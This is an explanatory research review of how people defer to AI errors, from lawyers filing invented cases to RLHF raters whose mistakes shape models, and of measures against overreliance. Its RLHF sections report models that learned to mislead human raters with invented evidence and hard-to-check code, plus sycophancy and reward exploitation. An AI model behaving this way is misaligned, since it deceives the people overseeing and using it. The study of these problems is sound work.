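Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions on AI errors. By May 2026 it listed more than 1,400 cases from the previous three years, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The number of new decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter, after seeming to grow exponentially as late as the previous autumn. At that pace, the total would pass 2,000 by December 2026.

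These numbers are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem. The database includes people who represent themselves, who may never have heard of the problem. Most importantly, growing use of AI could raise the count even if everyone were becoming more careful. For example, if lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 2% contain an invented case, the count is 200. If they file 40,000 the next year and the rate falls to 1%, the count doubles to 400. The recent plateau could mean lawyers are checking more or the tools are producing fewer invented cases, but it could also mean courts are catching or writing about a smaller share of the errors.

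A total also can't show whether people kept trusting AI after it failed them, so repeat offenders are better evidence. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose filings contained many invented cases. After learning that he had cited one made-up precedent, he promised that it wouldn't happen again, but a justice noted that he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". That week, a court sanctioned at least one other lawyer for continuing to file AI fabrications after a warning.

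Wagner told Scientific American that people tend to believe machines are infallible. That might explain why someone relies on a wrong answer once, but it is less convincing for someone who has just had to apologise for an AI's mistake. Pressure to save time seems a more plausible reason for doing it again. In a Boston University experiment with students using ChatGPT, some participants said the time limit made them check its answers less often. An employer may also have introduced AI precisely so that people would finish sooner.

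Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, emphasises that users often never find out whether the AI was right. A lawyer hears about an invented case only if her opponent or the judge looks for it. If her AI tool invents a case in one brief out of 20, and someone catches one in five of those, she will hear about a problem in one brief out of 100, and the other 99 will look like successes.

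A lawyer also has less reason to check an AI's citations when errors are rarely caught. If checking a brief takes an hour that she could have billed at $300, and not checking gets her in trouble once in 100 briefs, then checking saves her money only if the trouble costs her more than $30,000. This calculation ignores her duty to her client and the court. It also assumes that she knows the odds, but a lawyer who has never been caught may think they are much lower.

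Neither of these fully explains the Alabama lawyer, who had learned the truth and had every reason to check his next filing. A few such cases show that some people keep following an AI after a confirmed error with serious consequences. To find out how common that is, researchers would need to know how many lawyers stopped using AI, or started checking it, after their first mistake, but those lawyers don't appear in the database a second time.

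### What users do after meeting a hallucination

Surveys can include the people who changed their habits. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a language model). Five had never used a language model. Of the rest, 49% reported that their trust had not changed, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot.

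The 49% may overstate how many people saw an error and lost no trust. Only 68% of the users said they had come across a hallucination themselves, and the others said they hadn't or weren't sure. If the 51% who lost trust all came from that 68%, they would make up three-quarters of it. The true share is probably lower, because some participants lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One wrote that the example made every answer they had ever received feel insecure.

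Participants who lost trust in the tool seldom gave it up. Two reported using language models less, and others said they had returned to ordinary web searches. One had become suspicious but wrote, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less". Asked whether they verified the answers, 38% said always, 51% said selectively and 11% said never.

Many people said they checked answers for university work or their jobs but accepted them for everyday questions. This is close to what they would do if they weighed the effort of checking against the benefit of catching an error. One participant trusted the answers completely when "it's ok to be wrong" and only 70% to 80% when they had to be correct.

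These are self-reports, and some are contradictory. Ryser and colleagues found participants who said they always verified ChatGPT's output but also admitted relying on its summaries uncritically. When Yazan and colleagues recorded people's browsing instead of asking about it, almost a third never opened an ordinary website to check any of six answers. The survey also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. That can be true even if only 11% of people never check anything, because people who check their most important answers may still accept the rest unchecked.

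## How does a rater's deference get into a trained model?

Developers train models on raters' judgments, so a rater who accepts a wrong answer from an AI can affect everybody who uses the model, while an employee who does the same mostly puts her own work at risk.

### From a rater's choice to a model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. Raters first compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers then train a separate model, called a reward model, to give outputs scores that predict the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

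The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two outputs. Suppose A is wrong but convincing, B is right, and raters pick A 60% of the time. A's fitted score will then exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The third step can turn this small gap into a strong tendency. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, with a weight *β*. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of giving A instead of B become:

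$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

If the model originally gave A 10% of the time and B otherwise, a weight of 1 raises A's share to 14%, and a weight of 0.1 raises it to 86%. Real training often stops short of the optimum, but a slim majority of raters can still have a large effect.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so a rater's general trust in AI cancels out if she trusts both outputs equally. Her deference matters when she misses an error and then chooses on some other basis, such as which answer sounds more confident. Suppose she always picks B if she spots A's error, and picks A 80% of the time if she misses it. She has to spot the error more than 37.5% of the time for B, the correct answer, to get the higher score. If she spots it 25% of the time, she picks A 60% of the time, as in the example above.

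### What raters learn from earlier errors

Raters seldom find out whether their judgments were right, partly because developers need them most for questions that have no reliable answer to check against. Rating is therefore closer to the experiments in which Jones and colleagues withheld the answers. In those experiments, an adviser's past errors had no detectable effect on its influence.

A rater may also read the outputs before working on the question, and so have no answer of her own. If she judges many outputs in the same fluent style, she can't use the style to identify the wrong ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research indicating that people may still treat such a style as a sign of accuracy. If she doesn't know which model wrote an output, she can't take that model's earlier errors into account.

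When two outputs contradict each other on a fact, the rater knows that at least one is wrong, a warning she would not get from a single adviser. She gets no warning if both make the same mistake, which is quite possible when they come from the same model.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether early errors make raters more careful. In the study, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Everyone then checked the same seven further figures, four of which were wrong.

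Participants who started with three wrong figures caught about as many of the later errors as those who started with three correct ones. Beck and colleagues don't mention telling participants whether their corrections were right, but participants could see the table on the screen, so many had probably noticed some of the early errors. They may already have had firm opinions about AI, or they may have checked each figure afresh.

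Raters are supposed to check each output afresh, so it isn't a fault in itself if they don't stay suspicious after an error. It becomes a problem when a rater can't tell whether the next output is right, because a reason to doubt the source might then be her only protection. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

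### Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

If raters miss certain errors, a model can earn higher scores by making its errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

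The researchers then paid people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code. These were the shares of wrong outputs that people approved:

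| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, raters' false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task, while the models' answers barely became more accurate. The raters had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

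After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but could pass all the tests raters wrote. Wen and colleagues had based the programming reward on raters' behavior in a pilot study, where raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, people approved the models' wrong outputs far less often.

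Other researchers have often cited these results as evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes this, mainly because the code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

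Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

They argue that the model wasn't exploiting the reward even then, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy did not improve much. The rerun did not include human raters, so we can't tell from it whether the new arguments would have misled people.

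*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often shortens text, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point is partly reasonable, since a rater with three minutes can read only a fraction of the passage. But she can search it for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The original paper also presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits.

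The programming result has held up better, although Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was a deliberately weak test, so the result is better evidence of what happens when a reward misses the same errors as raters than of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

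Both sides accept that the risk exists. Chandna and colleagues say that production systems have learned to mislead people, though from the feedback of ordinary users rather than hired raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis in which human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

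More recent work suggests that what a model learns depends on the reward model's weaknesses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), language models learned to invent specific details under one reward model and to deflect questions under another. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, persisted but did not grow. These results concern errors that reward models fail to detect, some of which human raters might catch.

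### Deferring to an assistant

Wen and colleagues' raters were misled by the output they were reviewing. Raters who have an AI assistant can also go wrong by accepting its opinion of the output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is given the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

A rater can miss an error because the output itself misleads her or because she defers to an AI assistant that helps her judge it. When the output misleads raters, training rewards the errors they miss, so the problem can grow as training continues. When a rater defers to a mistaken assistant, her label repeats the mistake, and the developer pays for a human check without getting one. Comparing labels made with and without the assistant could reveal the second problem but not the first, because the output could mislead raters in both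 cases.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs of deference to assistants among 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. On questions that an AI model got wrong when working alone, the majority view of three raters was right 37% of the time without help and 21% of the time with help from the same model. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% and 61.7%), because assisted raters did better on questions the model got right. A developer looking only at overall accuracy would miss the problem. The researchers did not design these comparisons to isolate the effect of the assistant, so other differences may have contributed.

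### How far do the advice experiments apply to raters?

Most evidence on how people respond to an AI's errors comes from students and members of the public. Raters may have more practice and earn more for accurate work, and developers can check or combine their judgments.

Practice probably helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. They were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after many had gained experience. However, they could search the web, a source of truth that many raters lack. Both this study and the one by Beck and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, which psychologists also use to find participants, so "raters" and "members of the public" are sometimes much the same people.

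Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%, which made no meaningful difference. The bonus was worth only 7.5 pence on average, so this is weak evidence that larger rewards would also fail. But Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and they still approved most of the wrong answers from the model trained with RLHF.

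A developer can reward raters for accuracy only on outputs for which it knows the correct answer. If it mixes some of these outputs into the raters' work and tells them how they did, it gives them the kind of feedback that helped people learn in the advice experiments. Auditing raters without telling them the results would identify careless ones but teach them nothing about the model.

Combining judgments works when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. In the fact-checking study, taking the majority view raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But while combining judgments removes random mistakes, it strengthens shared ones. If each of three independent raters has a 60% chance of preferring the same convincing wrong answer, the majority will prefer it 65% of the time. With nine raters, the figure is 73%.

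Developers may struggle to detect bad labels from a reward model's performance. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the human choices used to train two reward models. Reversing 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred output by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about a sixth of the choices for the smaller model, or a third for the larger one, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected outputs.

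Which choices were reversed also mattered. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. A rater's deference therefore probably does more harm than random carelessness, since she is most likely to be swayed when she finds it hard to choose.

Wu also tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. After 50 people had chosen between pairs of AI responses, Wu sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to object in 91% of these cases. This suggests that many of their first choices were not based on a careful reading they could later recall, though it does not show that those choices were wrong.

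### Where human judgment still enters

People no longer supply all the judgments that developers use in training. For problems with checkable answers, such as many in maths and programming, a program can check the model's answer and set the reward. A rater's deference then cannot directly affect the reward, but the reward can still be wrong if the check is weak. For example, code that passes a weak set of tests would be rewarded even if it fails elsewhere.

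*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes preference training as largely concerned with style and subtle human preferences. That may limit the harm that rater error does to factual accuracy, but style can also help make a wrong answer convincing. The textbook says that many projects now replace human comparisons with AI feedback or existing reward models. It also says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, so outsiders can't measure how much rater error has got into a particular model.

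AI raters can be more accurate than people. One built by Jain and colleagues was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority view of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. AI raters can also abandon their choices under pressure. The median rater among the thirteen Wu tested did so 91% of the time.

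Replacing human raters with AI doesn't remove human judgment. Jain and colleagues note that people still help train and evaluate the AI raters. People also write the rules that some AI raters apply. An AI rater that learned from people who preferred a convincing wrong answer 60% of the time could repeat that preference across far more outputs than those people could read. But a developer that needs fewer human labels can spend more time on each one.

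Human judgment matters again when developers test the finished model. If the test raters miss the same errors as the training raters, their approval can rise even though the answers are no better, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

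## What reduces unwarranted deference among users and raters?

Helping people check a particular answer seems to reduce unwarranted deference more reliably than reminding them that AI makes mistakes. But people still accept many wrong answers even with the better measures, and some of these measures also make them reject good advice.

### Warnings

Many chatbots display a line saying that they can make mistakes. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar warning on 419 people. The researchers had an older version of ChatGPT answer general questions truthfully, then rewrite each answer once with a small fabrication and once with a large one. For a question about the colour of the sun seen from space, the three answers were white, pale violet and neon green. Participants rated the accuracy of such answers from 1 to 5, and about half the participants saw a warning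 with every answer.

| Answer | Average rating without a warning | Average rating with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of the fabricated answers and left ratings of the true ones almost unchanged, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. Even with the warning, they rated small fabrications above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers had also asked them to judge accuracy, which someone using a chatbot for a task may never do.

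Warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no visible difference to how often they changed a diagnosis on its advice. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, in favour of the other. They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. Students followed the advice so rarely that a warning had little room to lower the rate. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, switching was also not clearly a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps people reject bad advice.

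*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is a better test of that, because about half of the advice participants saw was wrong. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and guessed how many beans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

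On the LSAT questions, people resisted wrong advice 56% of the time with the reminder and 44% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They also followed correct advice slightly more often with the reminder (71% versus 66%), though this could be chance. In the bean task, the reminder did not make people significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with wrong answers from AI. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They cite the experiment by Bo and colleagues as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. If anything, the reminder's results point the other way, since it changed some of what people did without significantly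 lowering their ratings of the advice's accuracy.

The review's overall conclusion is still plausible. A general warning appears with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show people which ones to check. It can only prompt them to use what they already know, which is enough to reject a neon green sun but not a subtle error in an unfamiliar subject. Bo and colleagues add that regular users may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

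More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people got better at catching an AI's errors, across three kinds of task, after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court cases, for example, knows to check the case citations in a draft first. But the review found no study that compared how carefully people check riskier and safer kinds of content, so it is unclear how much they already focus on the riskier kinds without being warned.

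### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to answer a question before they see the AI's answer gives them something to compare it with. Researchers call measures like this *cognitive forcing functions*, because they interrupt the habit of accepting advice automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them, including one that required a first answer, with two ordinary ways of showing an AI's advice and explanation. The 199 participants tried to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it.

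When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people with an ordinary explanation. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the figures were 26% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A third group, which had no AI, found the right ingredient in 49% of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 27% for people with a forcing function and 8% for people with an ordinary explanation. The forcing functions recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't attribute the improvement to answering first in particular. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which may discourage companies from using them.

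Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered the LSAT questions before seeing the AI's advice, and without a reminder they still followed 56% of the wrong advice. Their first answers were right only 36% of the time, so many of them probably had little confidence in the answers they gave up.

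A small study suggests that people defer less to an AI when they are more confident in their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answers. When they disagreed with the AI, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied their odds of adopting its answer by 0.58. If someone with the lowest confidence switched 80% of the time, someone with the highest would switch about 31% of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The result implies that answering first offers little protection to people who feel unsure or who confidently make the same mistake as the AI.

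### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources make an answer easier to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. These were the shares of people whose final answer agreed with Theta's:

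| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a remedy for deference should do. Much of the protection against wrong answers disappeared when an explanation came with the links. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial run.)

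Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but ignored them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they still got most of these questions wrong even though the linked pages were generally accurate.

Links can also reassure people. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' confidence in their final answer averaged 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer seem more credible, so people could be more likely to defer to a chatbot that cites bad sources.

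Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 430 million for the continent and 213 million for Brazil, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so agreement may have been lower because those questions were easier. If the contradictions did reduce agreement, a tool that highlighted them could help more people notice them, which is one of the measures the researchers suggest.

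### When people reject good advice

A measure can reduce overreliance by making people follow less advice overall, including correct advice. Bo and colleagues also tested advice that left out the final answer. In the bean task, for example, participants saw the AI's calculation without its last step and had to work out the recommended number themselves.

When the advice hid the answer, people resisted unhelpful advice 43% of the time, compared with 15% for ordinary advice. But they also followed helpful advice less often, 67% of the time instead of 91%. These figures count any move towards the recommended number as following the advice. Under the strictest definition, which counts only adopting the number almost exactly, hiding the answer made no difference to how often people resisted unhelpful advice.

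By the looser measure, hiding the answer prevents 28 mistakes for every 100 pieces of unhelpful advice and causes 24 for every 100 pieces of helpful advice. It therefore causes more mistakes than it prevents if the AI's advice is helpful in more than about 54% of disagreements. Many users of a good chatbot will get helpful advice more often than that. A hospital might still hide the answer if following bad advice could kill a patient and ignoring good advice would only cause a delay.

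Other measures had similar drawbacks. Highlighting the words the model was least certain of raised resistance to wrong LSAT advice from 44% to 62%, but the share of correct advice that people followed fell from 66% to 52%, though this drop could be due to chance. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, the instruction to stay cautious also made people benefit slightly less from correct advice.

Overall accuracy can hide these harms and benefits, as it did for the assisted raters in the study by Shi and colleagues. The forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* helped when the AI was wrong but left overall accuracy about the same.

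### Dividing the work between an AI and raters

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to combine AI and human judgments in their fact-checking study. It used 1,918 sentences, each with a reference answer set by the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. The AI rater was more accurate than individual human raters (87.7% versus 75.1%).

With a gap this large, asking people to review all the AI's verdicts could easily make the results worse. The researchers instead looked for sentences that people judged more accurately than the AI did. Their AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

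When 62% or fewer of the runs agreed, the researchers used the human raters' majority view instead. This applied to 280 sentences, on which people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using the raters' view for these sentences raised the accuracy of the whole system to 89.3%.

This arrangement reduces the harm from deference because raters never have to decide whether to overrule a confident AI. It also means nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the published percentages, the AI made about 235 errors, about 110 of them in sentences that went to people, so no rater saw the other 125 or so. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the improvement might be smaller on new sentences.

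### What raters should see

The next question was whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. The researchers tested nine displays, each on a separate group of raters, and had a tenth group work without help. There were about 72 people in each group. These were the results for three of the groups, split by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
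|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is worked back from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.)

Raters who saw the AI's judgments with its reasoning gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The tutorial had told them that the AI made mistakes, and the display repeated the warning. These warnings were not enough to stop raters from deferring to wrong judgments, though we can't tell whether they would have deferred more without them.

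The evidence display contained web searches and quotations but no conclusion, so raters had to reach their own. The display helped raters when the AI was right, and when the AI was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. The quotations can still be accurate when the AI's verdict is wrong, so a rater can use them to reach the right answer.

Showing evidence produced a statistically significant overall gain (p = 0.023), but it was the best of nine displays. If none of the displays had any effect, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one would look this helpful.

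Another display was a debate, in which raters saw two complete arguments from the AI, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. Debate is a well-known proposal for supervising advanced AI. Its proponents hope that a person can judge between two arguments even if she could not have found the answer alone. Here debate did not significantly help or hurt. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% without help.

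Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. They also had not trained their model to argue both sides, and each side got only one turn. They cite earlier research in which debate helped when the AI had information that the judge lacked, and did little otherwise. This result is therefore weak evidence against debate in general, but it does suggest that an opposing argument can prevent deference without improving accuracy.

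To see how well the whole system could do, the researchers collected more ratings with the evidence display. The majority of these raters were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%. However, the researchers opened this round to all previous participants, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A later round supports this explanation. By then, raters working without help had reached 82.7% on the full set. When these practised raters took over the low-confidence sentences, the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

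The most leading display, which showed the AI's evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence, now lowered raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. Practised raters had more to lose by deferring, because the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. A developer that tested a display on beginners could therefore choose one that makes the same people less accurate a few months later.

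### Items with known answers

Developers can mix items with known answers into raters' work and tell the raters how they did on them. This kind of feedback helped people resist wrong answers in experiments by Jones and colleagues and, when combined with rewards, in experiments by Shaw and Nave.

Paying for accuracy on such items may not be enough. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the AI got wrong. This change was barely significant, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The bonus also did not stop raters who saw the AI's judgments from following the wrong ones. Raters can work harder for a bonus without learning which of their answers were wrong or how far to trust the AI.

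Feedback can also work slowly if few items have known answers. Suppose a rater expects an AI assistant to be right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten of its answers, but it is right on only 60% of the items she gets. If she is right 74% of the time by herself, she would need feedback on about 12 typical items before she should trust her own judgment more than the assistant's. Raters in the assistance experiments handled about 14 sentences an hour. At that rate, reaching 12 items with feedback would take her more than eight hours if one item in ten had a known answer, but less than one hour if the developer put all 12 at the start.

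The developer could also use known answers to find where the AI tends to fail. It could then tell raters about those weaknesses, as in the 2023 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, so that raters wouldn't have to discover them one mistake at a time.

These methods are hardest to use where raters most need help. Trained fact-checkers could look up whether the Gemini sentences were true, but Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. They suggest that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack a good way to collect such answers.

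Giving raters feedback only on items that experts can settle can also mislead them if the AI is more accurate on those items. If it is right on 95% of them and 60% of the others, raters will learn from accurate feedback to trust it too much on the questions that nobody can check.

A developer can partly get around this by planting errors. If it changes a number in a correct answer or inserts a contradiction into an argument, it knows that the result contains a mistake, even if experts could not have settled the original question. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues were much better at catching mistyped figures than errors in applying the reporting rules. Raters who received feedback only on planted typing mistakes might get better at finding those without getting better at finding other errors.
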